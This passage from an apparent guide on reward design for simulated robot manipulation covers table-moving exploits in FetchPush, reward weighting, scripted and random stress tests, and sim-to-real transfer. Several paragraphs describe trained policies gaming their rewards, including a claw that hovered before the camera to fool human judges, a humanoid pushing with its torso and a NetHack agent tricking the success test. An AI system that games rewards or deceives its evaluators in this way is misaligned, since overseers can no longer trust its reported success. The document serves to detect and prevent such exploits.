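Under FetchPush's sparse reward, an arm that moves the table and has the block in place after 20 actions receives −20. If the designer subtracts 10 for moving the table, the total becomes −30, still much better than the −50 for failing. Pushing the block without moving the table would earn −25 if it took 25 actions, so that is now the best policy. But training may never reach this policy if the arm has so far learned only to move the table, because its first attempts at pushing will score worse than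 moving the table. The penalty has to exceed 30 before moving the table scores worse than failing.

In UniROS's UR5e task, the penalties for bad movements are only 2 and 5, while the bonus for having the cube within tolerance is 20. If someone added a penalty of 5 per action for moving the table, an arm that brought the cube to its target that way would still gain a net 15 for every action that kept the cube there. *GS-Playground* (2026), which describes a newer simulator, has a similar imbalance in its cube-lifting task. Avoiding the floor has a weight of 0.25, avoiding a collision between hand and box has a weight of 0.5, and closing the gripper at the right place has a weight of 20. Small weights make sense for contact that is merely undesirable, but they would be a poor way to forbid it.

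If the penalty is very large, an untrained arm that often hits the table by accident may learn to avoid the table altogether. Similarly, the arms that Andrychowicz and colleagues trained on distance rewards sometimes learned not to touch the box. Gallouédec and colleagues point out that a dense reward with several criteria needs a weight for each one, and these weights also have to be tuned.

Multiplying rewards avoids some of this tuning. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated humanoid that was supposed to push a package with both hands but leaned on it with its torso. Their system, which uses an AI model to write and revise reward code, changed the reward to multiply the package's forward motion by a measure of two-handed contact. Forward motion then earned nothing unless both hands were in contact with the package.

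The same method would work for a table if the reward for progress were positive, but it would backfire with FetchPush's dense reward, which is minus the distance. Multiplying −0.20 by zero gives 0, so the arm would get the highest possible reward for moving the table.

Removing the joint is the best of these remedies for the table, because it takes little effort and leaves nothing to tune. I expect many designers to keep the finger joints, and in that case the combined test is a better safeguard than a penalty.

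### Checks before training

The designer should begin by listing every joint in the scene and what each one is supposed to move. For a pushing task, the list should contain the arm's joints, the block's free joint and perhaps two finger joints. Any other joint needs an explanation, including the three slide joints that the Fetch robot's code appears to give its "fixed" base. Software can produce the raw list. ManiSkill's programming interface, documented in *mani_skill.envs.scene*, has one command that returns all the single objects in a scene and another that returns all the jointed ones. The first command returns static and dynamic objects together, so the designer still has to check which kind the table is.

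The list should also include masses and friction, because a list of joints alone wouldn't show a mistake like the Farama Foundation's, in which the pushed object was no denser than air.

Next, a scripted arm, meaning one that follows fixed commands instead of a learned policy, should try to move each part that is supposed to be fixed. For a table and a gripper, a reasonable procedure is:

1. Push each side of the table for a full attempt, as hard as the controller allows. Push near a corner as well, to see whether the table turns.
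2. Press down on the table top and drag it in each direction, then lift it by the rim.
3. Drive the closed gripper into a block that is fixed to the world, at the highest speed the controller can reach. A fixed block is a harder test than a loose one, which would slide away.
4. Repeat a moderate push a hundred times without resetting the scene, to find parts that creep.
5. Reset the scene and confirm that every part is back where it started.
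6. Record the largest displacement of each part in each of these trials.

A table with no joints will show exactly zero displacement, while one that only looked fixed because it was heavy will usually move somewhat. UniROS deletes its cube and creates a new one at each reset to clear leftover motion, but the designer has to check the other parts separately.

A scripted arm tries only the actions its author thought of. Running a few hundred attempts with random actions, and recording the same displacements, is an easy way to find some of the problems the script misses.

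### Checks after training

The program should keep recording the largest displacement of every supposedly fixed part during training, separately from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends keeping a separate record of real task performance because the policy optimises the reward as written, not what its designer intended. An average can miss rare failures. If one attempt in a hundred moves the table 16 cm and the others don't move it at all, the average is 0.16 cm, well under the limit in the combined test.

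Someone should also watch the attempts that score best. In the StarCraft case, rewards were going up and the researchers thought training was on course until they looked at what the controllers were doing. Video can also mislead. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged from a single camera angle whether a robot claw had grasped an object, and the claw learned to hover between the object and the camera. A second camera angle would make it harder to fool the judges this way.

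Watching a random sample of videos reliably reveals only common behaviours. If a tenth of the successful attempts use a forced grasp, a viewer who watches 20 at random has an 88% chance of seeing at least one. If only a hundredth do, the chance falls to 18%. It is better to choose some videos from the attempts with the largest recorded displacements and, with MAP-Elites, from cells that nobody expected the search to fill.

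Two 2026 studies of rewards written by language models give an idea of how often such problems still occur in simulated manipulation. Both test Eureka, which has a language model propose reward code, trains a policy on each proposal and uses the results to write better ones. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined rewards for 20 tasks with simulated hands and found that 10.4% of Eureka's reward functions led to high reward without success at the task, compared with 4.7% for another system, URDP. In one task, a hand that was supposed to open a pair of scissors held them slightly open and went on collecting reward.

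A designer can detect the scissors problem by checking whether the reward rises while the success rate doesn't. This check wouldn't have caught the moved table, which passed the success test. Lee and colleagues report cases closer to the moved table. With a reward written by Eureka, their humanoid threw the package to its goal, although the instructions were to keep contact and push. With an early reward from their own system, the humanoid succeeded in every attempt by pushing the package with its torso.

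Lee and colleagues had an AI model watch videos and rate how well the behaviour followed the instructions, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The torso-pushing policy scored 0.30. After several rounds in which another model reviewed videos and revised the reward, the score rose to 0.68. In a separate comparison on two tasks, adding the video review raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82, the largest gain from any part of the system. Because a model produced these ratings, their exact values should be treated with some caution. On 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka scored 0.87 without video review, and the new system scored 0.95. Simple tabletop scenes like FetchPush may therefore be less prone to this problem than tasks for a whole humanoid body.

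A designer who switches to a better learning algorithm should repeat these checks, even if the scene hasn't changed, because the new algorithm may find exploits that earlier ones missed. Dharna and colleagues describe a controller for the dungeon game NetHack that appeared to reach a character called the Oracle in 40% of attempts. It was actually eating a mould that caused hallucinations, which made other monsters look like the Oracle to the success test. Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this exploit.

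### Real tables shift and real fingers yield

Real tables aren't perfectly rigid, which is one objection to simulating the table without joints. A policy trained against an immovable table might press far too hard on a light desk, and one trained with rigid fingers might rely on contact that real fingers can't provide.

Details of contact affect whether a policy works on a real robot. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (2018), Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues trained policies in MuJoCo to push a puck with a Fetch arm, then ran them on a real one. A policy trained with a single set of physical properties failed all 10 real trials. When they varied the properties between simulated attempts, the same kind of policy succeeded in 67% of real trials, and one with a memory of earlier observations succeeded in 89%. The policy with memory succeeded in only 48%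 when they held the puck's friction constant during training.

They varied 95 properties, including the masses of the arm's parts, the friction of the puck, the delay between actions and the height of the table, which ranged from 73 to 77 cm. They don't list movement of the table during an attempt. The experiment shows that a policy can push objects on a real table without having practised on one that slides. It doesn't prove that such movement is unimportant, since nobody compared policies trained with and without it. Varying simulated physics like this is still an established way to train policies for real robots, and *RARM* (2026), a paper on rewards for manipulation, lists it among the main approaches.

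If the real table moves noticeably when pushed, the designer can model that much movement and no more. A spring with a stiffness of 10,000 newtons per metre lets the table shift 5 mm under a steady 50-newton push and then brings it back. A sudden push of the same force can move it up to twice as far, or 1 cm, if nothing damps the motion, so keeping the 1 cm limit would take some damping or a stiffer spring. The fingers can have a similar spring that matches the real gripper. UniROS documents its pushing task for both a simulated and a real UR5e. With a pair like that, a designer could measure how far the real parts move and set the spring and the limits to match.

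Only a part that can move a little needs the combined test and the displacement records. I therefore think most projects should start with a rigid table and add movement only if the policy has trouble on the real robot.

### When moving the support is acceptable

The other objection is that moving the table may be a good solution. Someone who wants a cup brought within reach probably won't mind if the robot pulls the tray the cup stands on. One of ManiSkill's tasks even requires the arm to use another object, an L-shaped tool, to pull in a cube that is out of its reach.

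Restrictions can also hide useful behaviour. Simulations of walking robots usually end an attempt when the torso drops below a certain height, which saves computing time and makes learning more stable. Dharna and colleagues describe how one team removed this rule while searching for varied ways of walking. The robot immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, with its feet hardly touching the ground. The rule would have ended the attempt before the robot could learn this.

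Whether to forbid a motion depends on what the result is for. To see what a search can find, the designer can leave the table movable and report two success rates, one for distance alone and one for the combined test. If these are 90% and 35%, at least 55% of the attempts got the block to the target while breaking a restriction, and the displacement records show which of them moved the table. If the policy is meant for a robot at a bolted-down workbench, the simulated bench should have no joint, because practice at sliding it is wasted.

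The gripper experiment was meant to show what the arm could do without grasping. The researchers could have got both that result and the forced grasps from one search by keeping the forced grasps in a separate grid and filling the main grid only with controllers that left the fingers shut.
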